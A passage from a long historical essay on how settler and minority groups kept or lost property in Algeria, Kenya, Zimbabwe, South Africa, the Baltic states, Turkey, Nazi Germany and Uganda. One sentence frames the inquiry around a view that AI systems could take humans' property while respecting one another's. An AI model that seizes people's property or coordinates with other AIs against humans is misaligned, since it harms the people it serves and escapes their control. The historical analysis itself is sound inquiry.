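About a million Europeans lived in Algeria in early 1962, roughly a tenth of the population. The Evian Accords ended nearly eight years of war between France and the National Liberation Front (FLN), which took power at independence. *Les accords d'Evian* (2025), a summary by the Algerian political party RCD, describes a ceasefire from March 19, a referendum within three to six months, and guarantees if voters chose independence. The accords promised compensation for any property taken and gave French nationals certain rights in Algeria for three years, according to CSVR's *Ceasefire Agreement between Algeria and France*.

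Most European settlers in Algeria left before they could use the rights promised in the Évian accords. The OAS, an armed group of settlers and soldiers who rejected independence, went on killing after the ceasefire. According to the Musée de l'Armée, the French army museum, the French army had orders not to intervene while several hundred thousand Europeans fled. Charles-Robert Ageron's *Les accords d'Évian (1962)* describes the accords as a bet on reconciliation between the two communities, which failed when both the OAS and the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, created insecurity in the second half of 1962.

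The new government then had to deal with farms, apartments and factories that nobody was running. An ordinance of August 1962 let local officials take charge of property if its owner had been away for more than two months, though an owner who came back could in principle reclaim it. Decrees in March 1963 made the takeover of "vacant" property lasting and put workers' committees in charge of the estates. A decree in October 1963 took the remaining French farms, including those whose owners had stayed.

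Only the last of these measures openly broke the Evian promise on expropriation. The earlier ones applied to property that owners had left behind, often because they feared for their lives, and a guarantee against expropriation does little for owners who can't safely stay.

France had some leverage over the new state, which needed its aid, teachers and markets. But the French government also wanted access to Saharan oil and the continued use of its nuclear test sites and a naval base. The accords also depended on cooperation between France and Algeria, which Ageron thinks succeeded better than people generally admit. That cooperation continued while Algeria took the settlers' farms, so France, despite its leverage, was evidently not willing to give it up for their sake.

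French taxpayers eventually paid some compensation. A 1970 law described the payments as an advance on what the former owners could claim from Algeria. It set fixed scales for valuing lost property and paid a smaller fraction of large losses than of small ones. Laws in 1978 and 1987 added more compensation. A European Court of Human Rights case in the database Lexploria concerns a mother and two daughters whose family estate near Oran included four pieces of farmland totaling 4,178 hectares. French officials valued it on the 1970 scale. Owners compensated on that scale waited at least eight years and recovered only part of what they had lost.

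Ten years after independence, the settlers had almost no property left in Algeria, and that was still true two generations later.

### Buying out the settlers in Kenya

Kenya had about 56,000 Europeans in 1962, less than 1% of the population, but they held much of its best farmland. The colonial government had reserved the White Highlands for them. It spent most of the 1950s fighting the Mau Mau uprising, in which land was a central grievance. When Britain accepted in 1960 that the African majority would govern, the market for European farms collapsed.

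SourceWatch's *Resettlement Schemes in Post-Colonial Kenya* reports that Britain promised to finance land resettlement in return for moderate settlers' support for independence. The colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, thought rapid political change could avoid racial conflict only if these moderates helped. The settlers therefore negotiated while Britain still governed Kenya and needed their support.

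A public board bought European farms, divided them up and sold the plots to African families on credit, under what became the Million Acre Scheme. Hansard (1961) records that its first purchases, in March 1961, were six holdings totalling 4,549 acres, at an average of £14.35 an acre, or about £10,900 per holding. Hansard (1962) reports that the plan had grown by December 1962, when the government expected to settle up to 70,000 families in five years at a cost of £27.5 million. Britain had promised up to £19.5 million of this, and other lenders included the World Bank, Britain's Colonial Development Corporation and the West German government.

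Britain contributed £10.1 million in grants and £10.0 million in loans to the scheme, which had bought more than 700 European farms, according to a later answer in Hansard. Britain then offered interest-free loans from 1966, partly to buy another 100,000 acres a year, according to Hansard (1965). It set aside £6 million for up to 400,000 acres, which works out at £15 an acre, about the same as the first purchases. Sellers could not have expected such prices without a large buyer in the market.

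According to The Elephant, British grants covered a third of the purchase price and the new farmers had to repay the rest. A family that bought land for £300 owed £200, plus any loan for cattle or equipment. *Introduction to problems of loan repayment on settlement schemes in Kenya* found that most borrowers had fallen heavily into arrears. Like the Irish landlords who had sold for cash, the sellers already had their money, so the arrears did not hurt them. But the Irish buyers had an easier start, because their repayments were lower than their old rent, while a Kenyan family had to earn its repayments from a plot it was only beginning to farm.

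By the mid-1980s, Kenya's Million Acre Scheme and later schemes for squatters had settled over 71,000 families on nearly two million acres, or about 28 acres each. The Elephant puts this at about 17% of the land white farmers had originally held. Africans bought much of the rest in private sales, often as whole farms.

Some of the best plots went to powerful people. Nation's *How Kenyatta government flouted loan deal* reports that President Jomo Kenyatta ordered officials to allocate 100-acre plots, which the loan agreements did not provide for. A senior official admitted that Kenya should have asked the World Bank and the Colonial Development Corporation first, but authorized his staff to carry on. He told the British High Commission that the idea had come from the officer in charge of the settlement fund.

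These allocations may have protected the remaining settlers. A minister who held a former European farm had a personal reason to defend land titles, including those Europeans still held. Bildad Kaggia, a former Mau Mau leader in Kenyatta's government, objected to making poor Africans buy land that he said Europeans had stolen from them, and he lost his post in 1964. Kenyatta also depended on Britain for military help as well as money, and he called in British troops when Kenyan soldiers mutinied in January 1964.

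Kenya's independence constitution required prompt and full compensation for land the state took, but because of the purchases, the government never had to decide whether to honor this on a large scale. About 41,000 Europeans were still in the country in 1969. Many of the family farmers had sold by the early 1970s, while ranchers, plantation companies and businesspeople were more likely to stay. The Delamere family, perhaps the best known of the settlers, still owns an estate of roughly 48,000 acres in the Rift Valley. The 2010 constitution reduced foreign owners' rights by turning their freeholds into leases of at most 99 years.

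### The ten-year lock in Zimbabwe

White people made up about 3% of Zimbabwe's population at independence in April 1980, yet some 6,000 white farmers held around 15.5 million hectares, about two-fifths of the country. White settlers had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule, then fought a guerrilla war against the parties that later replaced them in government. The war ended with the Lancaster House Agreement of December 1979, which included a constitution for the new state.

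The agreement included an unusually strong constitutional clause limiting when and how the government could take property. The state could take farmland for resettlement only if the owner was underusing it. It had to pay promptly and adequately, and the owner could send the money abroad. For ten years, the lower house of Parliament could amend this clause only by a unanimous vote. White voters elected 20 of the house's 100 members for at least the first seven years, so during that time a single white member could have blocked any change.

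Britain agreed to pay half the cost of resettlement and eventually contributed about £44 million, including some general budget support. Zimbabwe's government planned to settle 162,000 families by the mid-1980s but had settled only about 52,000 by 1990. It had to pay the other half itself, and it bought land mainly from owners who wanted to sell, so the farms it got were often poor or scattered. It also had reasons not to hurry, since white farmers grew most of the tobacco and much of the maize that reached the market, and Robert Mugabe, the prime minister, had seen neighboring Mozambique struggle after its Portuguese settlers fled.

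Ten years after independence, Zimbabwe's white farmers still had roughly three-quarters of their land. Parliament amended the constitution's property clause soon after the special restrictions on amending it expired in 1990. The clause had required prompt and adequate payment for land, but now required only fair payment within a reasonable time. A 1992 law made compulsory purchase easier. Mass seizures did not begin until 2000, almost a decade after the farmers lost their strongest legal protection.

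The government had meanwhile encouraged people to think that particular farms were safe. From the mid-1980s, an owner who wanted to sell had to offer the farm to the state first. If the state didn't want it, the owner received a certificate and could sell to someone else. Many of the white farmers who later lost their land had bought it this way after independence. They were relying on decisions by Mugabe's government as well as on a bargain between their parents and Britain.

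### Why the seizures began in 2000

In 1997, veterans of the independence war demanded pensions, and Mugabe gave them large payments that the budget could not support. The currency crashed that November. Mugabe also announced plans to take nearly 1,500 farms, though compensation now looked more expensive. Britain had been the main outside payer, but its new Labour government wrote that it had no special responsibility to pay for land purchases.

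In September 1999 trade unionists and other critics founded the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), which became a serious rival to Mugabe's party. Some white farmers gave it money and helped it campaign among their workers. In February 2000 about 55% of voters rejected a draft constitution that Mugabe supported, which would have let the state take farmland without paying for the land itself unless Britain provided the money. It was his first national defeat. Within weeks, war veterans and government supporters began occupying white-owned farms, and police mostly let them stay. In June the ruling party won 62 of the 120 elected seats in Parliament, and the MDC won 57.

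This suggests that the farmers' political activity had the opposite effect from the one Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for an old elite. They invested in de facto power, but by supporting the opposition they gave the government a reason to destroy that power. The farms housed hundreds of thousands of workers whom the ruling party suspected of supporting the MDC. Occupying the farms scattered those voters and provided land for the party's supporters. It is unclear how much Mugabe planned and how much he took over from veterans who were already angry, but he could have stopped the occupations and chose not to.

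Zimbabwe's white farmers still had a lot of economic leverage when the government seized their land, and ignoring it did enormous economic damage. The tobacco crop fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to 49 million in 2008. National output fell by more than 40% over roughly the same years, and hyperinflation destroyed the currency. Droughts, a war in Congo and reckless money printing also did part of the damage. But Mugabe remained president until 2017. Even a loss of exports that is terrible for the country may not deter rulers who think losing an election would be worse for them.

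Tobacco production later recovered and exceeded 350 million kilograms in 2025, with Black smallholders growing much of it under contract to merchants. The white farmers' skills were therefore scarce but replaceable, though replacing them took about two decades and the economy collapsed in the meantime.

Zimbabwe's white farmers could not save their farms through the courts. A constitutional amendment in 2005 gave the state ownership of the land it had listed for acquisition and barred the owners from challenging this in court. When southern Africa's regional tribunal ruled in the farmers' favor in 2008, Zimbabwe ignored the judgment, and the region's governments then suspended the tribunal.

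### A $3.5 billion promise

In July 2020 Zimbabwe agreed to pay the former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings, dams and other improvements, but not for the land itself, which it says Britain should pay for. The agreement covers about 4,000 farmers, an average of about $875,000 each.

The first payment was $1 million from a state-linked mining company, and the government asked for more time to find the rest (Rukuni, *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers*, 2021). Larger payments began in 2025 on different terms. Owners of the first 378 farms, with claims of $311 million, received 1% in cash and the rest in dollar bonds that pay 2% interest a year and mature in two to ten years (Zimbabwe Ministry of Finance, *Government of Zimbabwe delivers on commitment*, 2025). Polity's *Zimbabwe issues dollar bonds to pay ex farmers for land grabs* (2025) puts the first bond issue at $308 million.

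A bond on these terms is worth less than its face value. An investor who wanted a return of 15% a year, a plausible rate for lending to Zimbabwe, would pay about $79 for a $100 bond due in two years and $35 for one due in ten. Some farmers rejected the bonds, according to Bloomberg (2026).

By October 2026 the government had paid about $508 million, or less than 15% of the total. Only $12.6 million of this was in cash, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe’s US$521m Farmer Compensation Bill Signals New Phase in Capital Market Re-engagement* (2026) gives a higher figure, possibly because it adds the cash to the $508 million instead of including it. On either figure, nearly all the compensation so far consists of new promises from the government that seized the farms.

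The government has a reason to keep these promises because it wants to borrow abroad again (New Zimbabwe, *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million*, 2026). That gives the farmers some leverage, but only while lenders care about their claims.

Owners whose seized farms were covered by investment treaties between Zimbabwe and other countries have done somewhat better. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the state had paid $40 million for 93 of these farms, 36% of the total, and still owed $70.5 million. The owners of only 16 farms had been paid in full. Bloomberg reports that the government is transferring 67 foreign-owned farms, and that it is returning 840 farms to Black farmers and about 400 to white farmers.

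Some white farmers are working the land again, but seldom as owners. The Zimbabwean reports that about 400 farm in joint ventures with Black holders of land grants, and that another 400 kept farming throughout on smaller holdings. A few of the new operators are children of evicted farmers, occasionally on the same land, and they have kept more of their parents' expertise than of their property.

### The bargain in South Africa, 1990–96

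South Africa's white rulers negotiated from a stronger position. When President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC) in February 1990, white people ran the army and civil service and owned nearly all large businesses. The ANC could make the country very hard to govern, but it could not defeat the army. It also expected to inherit the economy, and by the time its leaders took office, they had largely stopped talking about nationalizing mines and banks.

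In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist Party leader and an ally of the ANC, proposed a compromise in which white politicians would share power for a limited period and existing civil servants' jobs and pensions would be protected. The interim constitution of 1993 included five years of power sharing and a property clause. In April 1994 the ANC won 62.6% of the vote, just short of the two-thirds needed to adopt the final constitution without help from other parties. Property was one of the last subjects in dispute before the parties agreed on a text in 1996.

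The result was section 25, which protects owners but also commits the state to land reform. Its text appears in the preamble of South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024*. The state may expropriate property only under a general law, for a public purpose or in the public interest, and with compensation that the affected people have agreed to or a court has decided or approved. The compensation must be "just and equitable". It should take account of:

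- the current use of the property
- how the owner acquired and used it
- its market value
- any state investment or subsidy
- the purpose of the expropriation

The section defines the public interest to include land reform. It also gives people who lost property because of racist laws after June 19, 1913, a right to restitution or other redress. (The Natives Land Act of that date barred Black people from buying land in most of the country.) So a court can award less than the market price, but the government can't set the amount on its own.

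Judges have disagreed about how much market value should count in setting compensation. The court papers of AfriForum (2026), a group that campaigns for Afrikaners' interests, discuss a 2005 case in which a majority of the Constitutional Court denied that market value had a central role but still used it as a practical starting point. If a farm would sell for 10 million rand and the state had paid for 3 million rand of improvements, a court using this method might start at 10 million and subtract some or all of the 3 million. The minority thought this gave market value too much weight and that courts should consider justice and equity from the start.

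Parliament can amend section 25, but it needs a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. Unlike Zimbabwe's protection, this requirement has no expiry date. In December 2021 it blocked an ANC amendment to allow expropriation without compensation, which won 204 votes but needed 267. The amendment failed partly because opponents of the existing clause couldn't agree on what should replace it. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical party that wanted the state to take custody of all land, voted against the amendment because it did not go far enough.

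### Land reform against its target

In 1994 the ANC promised to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years. It later moved the deadline to 2014 and then to 2030. By the late 2010s, the state's redistribution and restitution programs had transferred about a tenth of the land. The agricultural economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten also count private purchases by Black buyers and land for which claimants took cash instead, which brings the total closer to a quarter, still short of the original target after thirty years.

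Owners' legal rights explain only part of the delay. The Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge* reports a land rights group's argument that inflated costs slowed reform. But land reform has usually received less than 1% of the national budget, and the state has carried it out badly. In a judgment quoted in Politicsweb's *Landmark ConCourt judgments proves ANC impedes land reform, not the Constitution*, the court blamed the land department's "institutional incapacity" rather than the constitution or the courts. White farmers may have benefited as much from a slow bureaucracy as from section 25, but the two effects are hard to separate in the totals.

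### Who owns South Africa's wealth

Land is also a small part of what white South Africans own. *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993–2017* (Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin, 2022) estimates the distribution of all household wealth, including houses, pensions and shares, from tax records, household surveys and national accounts. The table gives its main results.

| Group of adults | Share of household wealth |
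|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 86% |
| Richest 0.1% | almost one-third |
| Richest 0.01%, about 3,500 people | 15% |
| Poorest 90% | 14% |

They found no sign that wealth had become less concentrated since the end of apartheid. Black South Africans could still have replaced some of the white rich without changing the top group's share. The growing number of Black South Africans among the top 1% of earners suggests that some did.

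But the racial gap in wealth is still very large. The Southern Centre for Inequality Studies in Johannesburg has estimated that the typical Black household has about 5% of the wealth of the typical white household. Czajka and Gethin's estimates for 2019 imply 6% to 8%, but they compare averages per person instead of typical households. Surveys tend to miss the very rich, so any figure for wealth by race is rougher than the figures for income.

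The South African government pressed companies to sell shares to Black investors under its Black Economic Empowerment policy. The buyers often borrowed the money or received a discount, and some of the largest stakes went to people close to the ANC. Cyril Ramaphosa, the party's chief constitutional negotiator, became one of the country's richest businessmen before he became president. As in Kenya, part of the new political class acquired the same kind of property as the old owners, which gave them a reason to protect it. The policy cost white shareholders some money, but far less than nationalization would have.

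### The Expropriation Act

Ramaphosa assented to the Expropriation Act on December 22, 2024, but the government published it only on January 24, 2025 (Ngcukaitobi 2025, *Expropriation Act*). Most accounts therefore say he signed it in January. The act is meant to replace a 1975 law that allowed expropriation for public purposes but not for the wider public interest that section 25 mentions.

The Act requires the state to try to buy the property on reasonable terms before expropriating it, except in urgent cases where it needs temporary use. Its most disputed part is section 12(3), under which it "may be just and equitable" to pay nothing for land taken in the public interest. It gives four examples:

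- The owner isn't using the land and mainly hopes to profit from a rise in its price.
- A state body holds land that it doesn't need and got for free.
- The owner has abandoned the land despite being able to control it.
- The land is worth no more than the state has invested in it or paid in subsidies.

None of these cases covers an ordinary working farm, unless the farm has received very large subsidies. But the list is open-ended ("including but not limited to"). AfriForum argues that this gives officials too much discretion, and that paying nothing is always unconstitutional because the constitution makes expropriation subject to compensation. The land rights group that the Legal Resources Centre represents replies that the section never requires zero payment, and that each expropriation would still need its own assessment. It also argues that owners who benefited from generations of unpaid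 labor should not receive public money for land where labor tenants already live.

The two sides are closer on procedure. BusinessTech's *Cyril Ramaphosa admits Expropriation Act is unconstitutional* (2025) reported in October on an affidavit in which the president accepted that parts of section 19 were unconstitutional. Those parts would mistakenly let the state expropriate property before an owner could challenge the matter in court. According to AfriForum's papers from June 2026, the government now accepts that, in non-urgent cases, the state and the owner must agree on compensation, or a court must set it, before the state takes property. AfriForum has therefore stopped asking the court to strike down the whole Act.

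The Act does not take effect until the president proclaims a starting date. He had not done so more than a year after signing it, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*, and AfriForum's June 2026 papers still discuss what should happen "if it is put in operation". Three judges of the High Court in Cape Town heard the challenges to the Act over five days in August 2026. The challengers include the Democratic Alliance, a member of the governing coalition (Hawker, 2026, *Unpacked*). The president's lawyers argued that the court could remove the faulty wording and keep the rest, according to eNCA's *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act* (2026).

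The United States has also put pressure on South Africa. According to Bizcommunity's *2025 the year land reform faced its ultimate test*, the Trump administration treated the Act as evidence that the state was seizing land along racial lines, though the Act was not in force and nobody could have lost land under it. In May 2025 the administration admitted a first group of 59 white South Africans as refugees, according to Engineering News' *AfriForum challenges constitutionality of Expropriation Act in court*. This backing gives white owners a powerful ally abroad, but it could also make them look disloyal at home, as support for the MDC did in Zimbabwe.

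### Leverage, outside money and the way out

The table compares the settlers' situation and what became of their property. Zimbabwe's last row describes 2026, 46 years after independence.

| | Algeria | Kenya | Zimbabwe | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained power | FLN after a war | elected African majority | elected Black majority | elected Black majority |
| Settlers' leverage | skills, until they fled | British aid and troops | farm exports | capital, skills, votes; at first the army |
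| Outside payer | France, years later | Britain and other lenders, at the sale | Britain, for a time | none on a large scale |
| Way out | to France, without their land | sale for cash | hard to take money out | emigration, some money abroad |
| Rulers' need for support | little need of settlers | needed Britain | needed land for supporters by 2000 | needed investors, later coalition partners |
| How rulers touched property | seizure | mostly purchase | purchase, then seizure | purchase, share sales |
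| After ten years | almost nothing | cash or remaining land | most of the land | nearly everything |
| After two generations | almost nothing | some large estates | small holdings, leases and bonds | not yet known |

Four cases are too few to isolate one cause, and the two extremes, Algeria and South Africa, differ in almost every way. Algeria became independent after a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, while South Africa transferred power through an election. Zimbabwe is more informative because the country, ruling party and many of the owners were the same in 1990 and 2000. The legal clause was already weaker in 1990, but the seizures came only after British money had stopped and the government had begun to fear losing an election. This timing fits the leverage view if leverage means the power to hurt the rulers themselves and not just the economy.

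Outside money made the most difference when it arrived before the property was in danger. Britain's payments in Kenya let settlers sell their land while they still had bargaining power. France's payments to the Algerian settlers reduced their losses but gave them no reason to stay, and Algeria would have saved no money by leaving their farms alone. In Zimbabwe, Britain paid for enough purchases to reduce the pressure for land in the early 1980s but not enough to end it. When the payments stopped, most of the farmers remained and still had most of the land.

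Being able to move people or money abroad easily had mixed effects. The Algerian settlers were French citizens who could reach Marseille in a day, so the most frightened left at once. Their departure removed skills that might have made the FLN want to protect the settlers who stayed, and it made their own property "vacant". In Zimbabwe, exchange controls made it hard for farmers to sell up and take the money abroad, so they kept investing in land they could not move. Several of South Africa's largest companies, including Anglo American and South African Breweries, moved their main stock market listings to London in the late 1990s. This put part of their owners' wealth beyond the reach of a future government while leaving the mines and breweries in place.

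The governments' need for support could protect settlers or ruin them, depending on whose support they needed. Kenyatta needed British help and had allies who had just bought farms, so he had little to gain from attacking the settlers who remained. Mugabe had similar reasons for restraint in the 1980s, but by 2000 he needed rewards for his supporters more than he needed the farmers' exports. In South Africa, the ANC won about 40% of the vote in 2024 and lost its majority. It formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, the party most white voters support. Two parties to the ANC's left, which wanted to expropriate land without compensation, had won about 24% between them. With them the ANC would have had a majority in Parliament, but not the two-thirds it needs to change section 25.

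## Whether one group can be expropriated while other owners stay secure

Zimbabwe's economy collapsed after the government seized white-owned farms. The cause may have been that other owners feared for their own property and stopped investing, or that the country lost the people who knew how to grow its main export. Only the first explanation supports Assadi's argument that taking one group's property makes everyone's less secure, even if the victims do no useful work. Mowshowitz thinks AIs could take humans' property while respecting one another's, and that this has commonly happened to groups that were rich but powerless.

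Four cases help to test these claims. Estonia and Latvia took the estates of German-speaking nobles after the First World War, Turkey taxed non-Muslims far more heavily than Muslims in 1942, Nazi Germany stripped Jews of their property, and Uganda expelled its Asian minority in 1972. Only the Baltic nobles had been a ruling group. The cases can show what damage the seizures did and whether other owners stayed safe, but not how often rulers consider a seizure and decide against it, because a seizure happened in all four.

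### Fear and lost skills

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. A minority owns and runs factories that produce 20 of them, and keeps 10 as profit, which leaves 90 for everyone else. The majority then seizes the factories and expels the owners. The new managers produce only 12, and other owners, frightened, cut their output from 80 to 77. The majority now has 89, slightly less than before.

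If the old owners had lived abroad and left the work to hired managers, the factories would still produce 20. With the same amount of fear, the majority would have 97, so it would profit from the seizure. Nearly three quarters of the actual fall in output, from 100 to 89, came from losing people who could run a factory, though someone who saw only the total might blame insecure property.

One way to distinguish the two harms is to look at which businesses suffer. Losing skilled people mostly hurts the businesses they ran, while fear of expropriation also reduces investment in businesses that have not been seized.

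### The Baltic German estates

When Estonia and Latvia declared independence from Russia in 1918, German-speaking nobles held 58% of the farmland in Estonia and 48% in Latvia, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Baltic Germans of all classes were less than 2% of Estonia's population and less than 4% of Latvia's. Estonia had 1,149 estates averaging 2,113 hectares, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. That comes to about 2.4 million hectares, more than half the country.

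Power passed to elected assemblies of Estonians and Latvians, and the nobles had little leverage left. Germany had lost the war, and Estonian and Latvian troops defeated a Baltic German force in June 1919. The new governments had also promised land to the soldiers they needed to fight the Bolsheviks. Estonia's land act of October 1919 took nearly all the estates at once. Latvia's reform of 1920 let each former owner keep about 50 hectares.

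The owners received very little for the land. Estonia's act left compensation to a future law, and three years later *The main issues confronting the minorities of Latvia and Eesti*, which takes the landowners' side, reported that there was still no such law. The same text put the payment for farm equipment at about a tenth of its market value. Estonia eventually allowed former owners a tenth of the land's prewar value, according to *Baltic States*, a 1939 newspaper report. Latvia decided in 1924 to pay nothing.

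Farming survived the reform, which created about 30,000 new farms in Estonia, according to the same newspaper report. By the late 1920s both countries were exporting a lot of butter and bacon. They lost few skills they couldn't replace, because most of the people who had worked the estates were still there, and Latvian peasants' farms had often been more productive than the estates even before the war.

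There is little sign of fear either. Foreign critics said the new states had no respect for property, but in 1927 investors in London and New York bought an Estonian government loan that the League of Nations had arranged. They wanted 7% interest, so they did not consider Estonia a very safe borrower. New farmers got much of their credit from state banks, perhaps because private lenders were nervous, but most of the farmers also had few savings and would have struggled to borrow anywhere.

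Even other Baltic Germans kept a great deal. Laurits (2010) describes how the urban middle class replaced the nobles as leaders of Estonia's German minority, while German-owned banks and large industrial firms kept far more economic influence than the group's size would suggest. The reform targeted large estates, although ethnicity clearly mattered too. *The main issues* notes that Latvia's president kept an estate of some 330 acres while his Baltic German neighbors lost theirs, but his estate was small by Baltic standards, which might also explain the difference.

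Ten years after the reform, the nobles had small farms and whatever they owned in the cities. Most Baltic Germans left for German-controlled territory between 1939 and 1941, and the Soviet Union annexed both countries in 1940. It nationalized the land, banks and large firms, and later forced the farmers who had benefited from the reform into collectives. But the Soviet Union was a foreign power that would hardly have spared these farmers if the nobles had kept their estates.

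### Turkey's wealth tax

Greeks, Armenians and Jews owned a large share of Istanbul's businesses in 1942, but the Turkish government wanted a Muslim business class instead. That November it introduced a wealth tax, officially to pay for the army and reduce wartime inflation. The law did not mention religion, but officials drew up separate lists for non-Muslims. In the largest category, which included rich merchants, Muslims were supposed to pay an eighth of their previous year's income and non-Muslims half, according to Ağır and Artunç's *Political Economy, Firm Survival and Entrepreneurship in Turkey* (2017).

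A Muslim merchant with an assessed income of 8,000 lira owed 1,000 lira, while a Greek merchant with the same assessment owed 4,000. The gap was often wider because officials guessed the incomes and taxpayers could not go to court. Taxpayers had about two weeks to pay in cash. If they didn't, the state could seize their property and that of relatives who lived with them. It also sent about 1,400 people, nearly all of them non-Muslims, to labor camps.

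A merchant whose money was tied up in stock or buildings had to sell quickly, often at a low price. The historian Ayhan Aktar studied the deeds of Istanbul properties sold to pay the tax. Muslims bought about 68% of what non-Muslims sold, and public bodies bought another 30%.

The government originally meant the tax to hit foreigners as well, but after their consulates complained, it agreed to charge them the same rate as Muslims. This fits the leverage view well, because a French merchant and a Greek merchant with Turkish citizenship might have had the same skills and the same kind of shop, but only the French merchant had a foreign government to intervene for him.

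Ağır and Artunç used business directories from 1929 to 1950 to follow Istanbul's firms, and identified the owners' communities from their names. Non-Muslim firms listed in 1941 were 9 percentage points less likely than comparable Muslim firms to survive until 1944. For firms founded in the late 1920s, the gap was 12 to 16 points. At least 91% of the non-Muslim firms that closed had not reappeared by 1950, so probably few owners had merely put their businesses in a Muslim friend's name.

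In *The Wealth Tax of 1942 and the Disappearance of Non-Muslim Enterprises* (2019), the published version of their study, Ağır and Artunç conclude that the tax replaced older, more productive firms with weaker Muslim-owned ones. This is indirect evidence of lost skills. The directories don't record output, so they infer productivity mainly from how well firms survived recessions. Many of the new firms would have failed anyway, since most new businesses are fragile and Turkey had a severe recession in 1945.

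The evidence on whether other owners became afraid is mixed. Muslims usually started about half of Istanbul's new firms, but they started more than 80% of the new firms in the 1944 directory. They would probably not have rushed to open businesses if they had thought they were next. However, manufacturers' share of new firms fell by about 2 percentage points in every community and by 10 points among corporations, and it had not recovered by 1950. Ağır and Artunç think the tax made even Muslims less willing to invest. That is possible, since a factory is harder to hide or move than a trading business, but the war and the revival of foreign trade could also explain the shift.

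Turkey abolished the tax in March 1944 and canceled the unpaid debts. The tax was proving hard to collect, foreign newspapers had attacked it, and the government wanted better relations with the Allies, who were now winning the war. The government did not refund what people had already paid. Non-Muslims started new firms afterwards, and by 1950 their share of new businesses was close to its old level.

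But the same people suffered later attacks. Rioters wrecked thousands of Greek-owned shops and homes in Istanbul in 1955, and in 1964 Turkey deported thousands of Greek citizens and froze their property. Two generations after the tax, the city's Greek community had almost disappeared. Muslim owners faced nothing comparable in those decades, so this case supports Mowshowitz's view more than Assadi's.

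### Germany's lost managers

Jews made up 0.8% of Germany's population in 1932 and held 15.8% of senior management positions in Berlin-listed companies. These managers' skills gave the largest firms a little leverage when the Nazis took power in January 1933. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, note that the government left large Jewish firms mostly alone until 1935 because it wanted to reduce unemployment. Smaller owners were already selling under pressure. After the pogrom of November 1938, the state fined the Jewish community a billion marks and forced the remaining Jewish owners to sell or close.

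Within ten years, German Jews had lost almost everything they owned in the country. About 304,000 of the 522,000 emigrated before the war, and the Nazis murdered most of those who stayed. After 1945 survivors and heirs recovered some property or received payment for it, but owners in East Germany generally had to wait until after 1990.

Huber and colleagues studied what happened to companies that lost Jewish managers. Many of these companies, such as BMW, did not belong to Jews and had no reputation as Jewish firms. Using the names and careers of senior managers at all 655 German companies listed in Berlin in 1932, they compared the share prices of the 408 that had employed Jewish managers with those of the 247 that had not. The two groups' prices had moved together before 1933. Afterwards, the average company with Jewish managers lost 22% of its management and about 10% of its value relative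 to the others. Ten years later the gap was still about 11%.

The damage was worst where the lost managers had been highly educated:

| Jewish managers as a share of the company's university-educated managers in 1932 | Fall in share price relative to companies without Jewish managers |
|---|---|
| less than 20% | no clear effect |
| 20% to 80% | 19% |
| more than 80% | 46% |

Companies also suffered when they lost managers who sat on many other companies' boards, but losing managers with long experience made no clear difference by itself. Huber and colleagues estimate that the dismissals reduced the total value of listed companies by about 1 billion marks, or 1.8% of a year's national income.

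This is the clearest evidence of lost skills in any of the four cases, but we can learn little from it about whether shareholders were afraid. If the treatment of Jews had frightened all shareholders equally, both groups' share prices would have fallen and the gap between them would not have changed. Share prices overall rose after 1933, which suggests that investors were not terrified, but rearmament was also increasing many companies' sales.

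Huber and colleagues also studied companies that the public thought of as Jewish, many of which had Jewish founders. Their shares fell by about 13% relative to others after 1935, were lowest in 1939, and fully recovered by 1943, once non-Jews had taken over all of them. Companies that had lost skilled managers did not recover. Wartime controls make share prices from 1943 less reliable, but the difference suggests that changing a company's owners did less lasting harm than dismissing the people who ran it.

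### How safe other German owners felt

Historians disagree about how secure property was for other Germans. Buchheim and Scherner argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that industrial firms kept real control over what they produced and where they invested. They say the state generally respected freedom of contract, partly because it believed private property made firms more efficient.

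Peter Hayes disagrees in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (2008), which describes constant threats to take over companies that did not serve the state's plans. In 1937 the government in effect confiscated the steel industry's iron ore fields at Salzgitter, and Hermann Göring, who was in charge of preparing the economy for war, broke the owners' resistance by threatening to prosecute them for sabotage. A memo from October 1938, probably by the head of Germany's biggest steel company, warned that expropriation would be unavoidable if the state was dissatisfied with the industry's performance.

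These owners were afraid, but the threats Hayes quotes were about output and exports, not what was happening to Jews. A non-Jewish industrialist could make himself safer by producing what the government wanted. Hayes thinks such people usually worried less about losing their companies than about losing business to more cooperative rivals. They had a reason to invest more in whatever the government asked for, whereas Assadi expects frightened owners to stop investing.

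The government also misjudged how much there was to take. *Fiscal destruction* (Ritschl 2019) reports that Nazi officials believed Jews owned up to 20% of Germany's wealth. If Jews had owned 20%, taking it all would have made other Germans 25% richer. *Financial destruction* (Ritschl 2019) finds that Jews' share of the country's real wealth was close to their share of the population. Taking 0.8% of all wealth would have made other Germans only about 0.8% richer. A correct estimate might not have protected Jews, because the Nazis openly aimed to destroy their livelihoods. But a minority of modest means can be at risk if its rulers think it is very rich.

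### The expulsion from Uganda

Most of Uganda's Asians came from families that had arrived from India under British rule. In 1972 they made up less than 1% of the population but owned 90% of businesses and paid 90% of tax revenue, according to a BBC report that Huber and colleagues cite. The tax figure seems too high, since the government also taxed coffee exports heavily and Africans grew most of the coffee. Still, Asians clearly dominated trade and industry.

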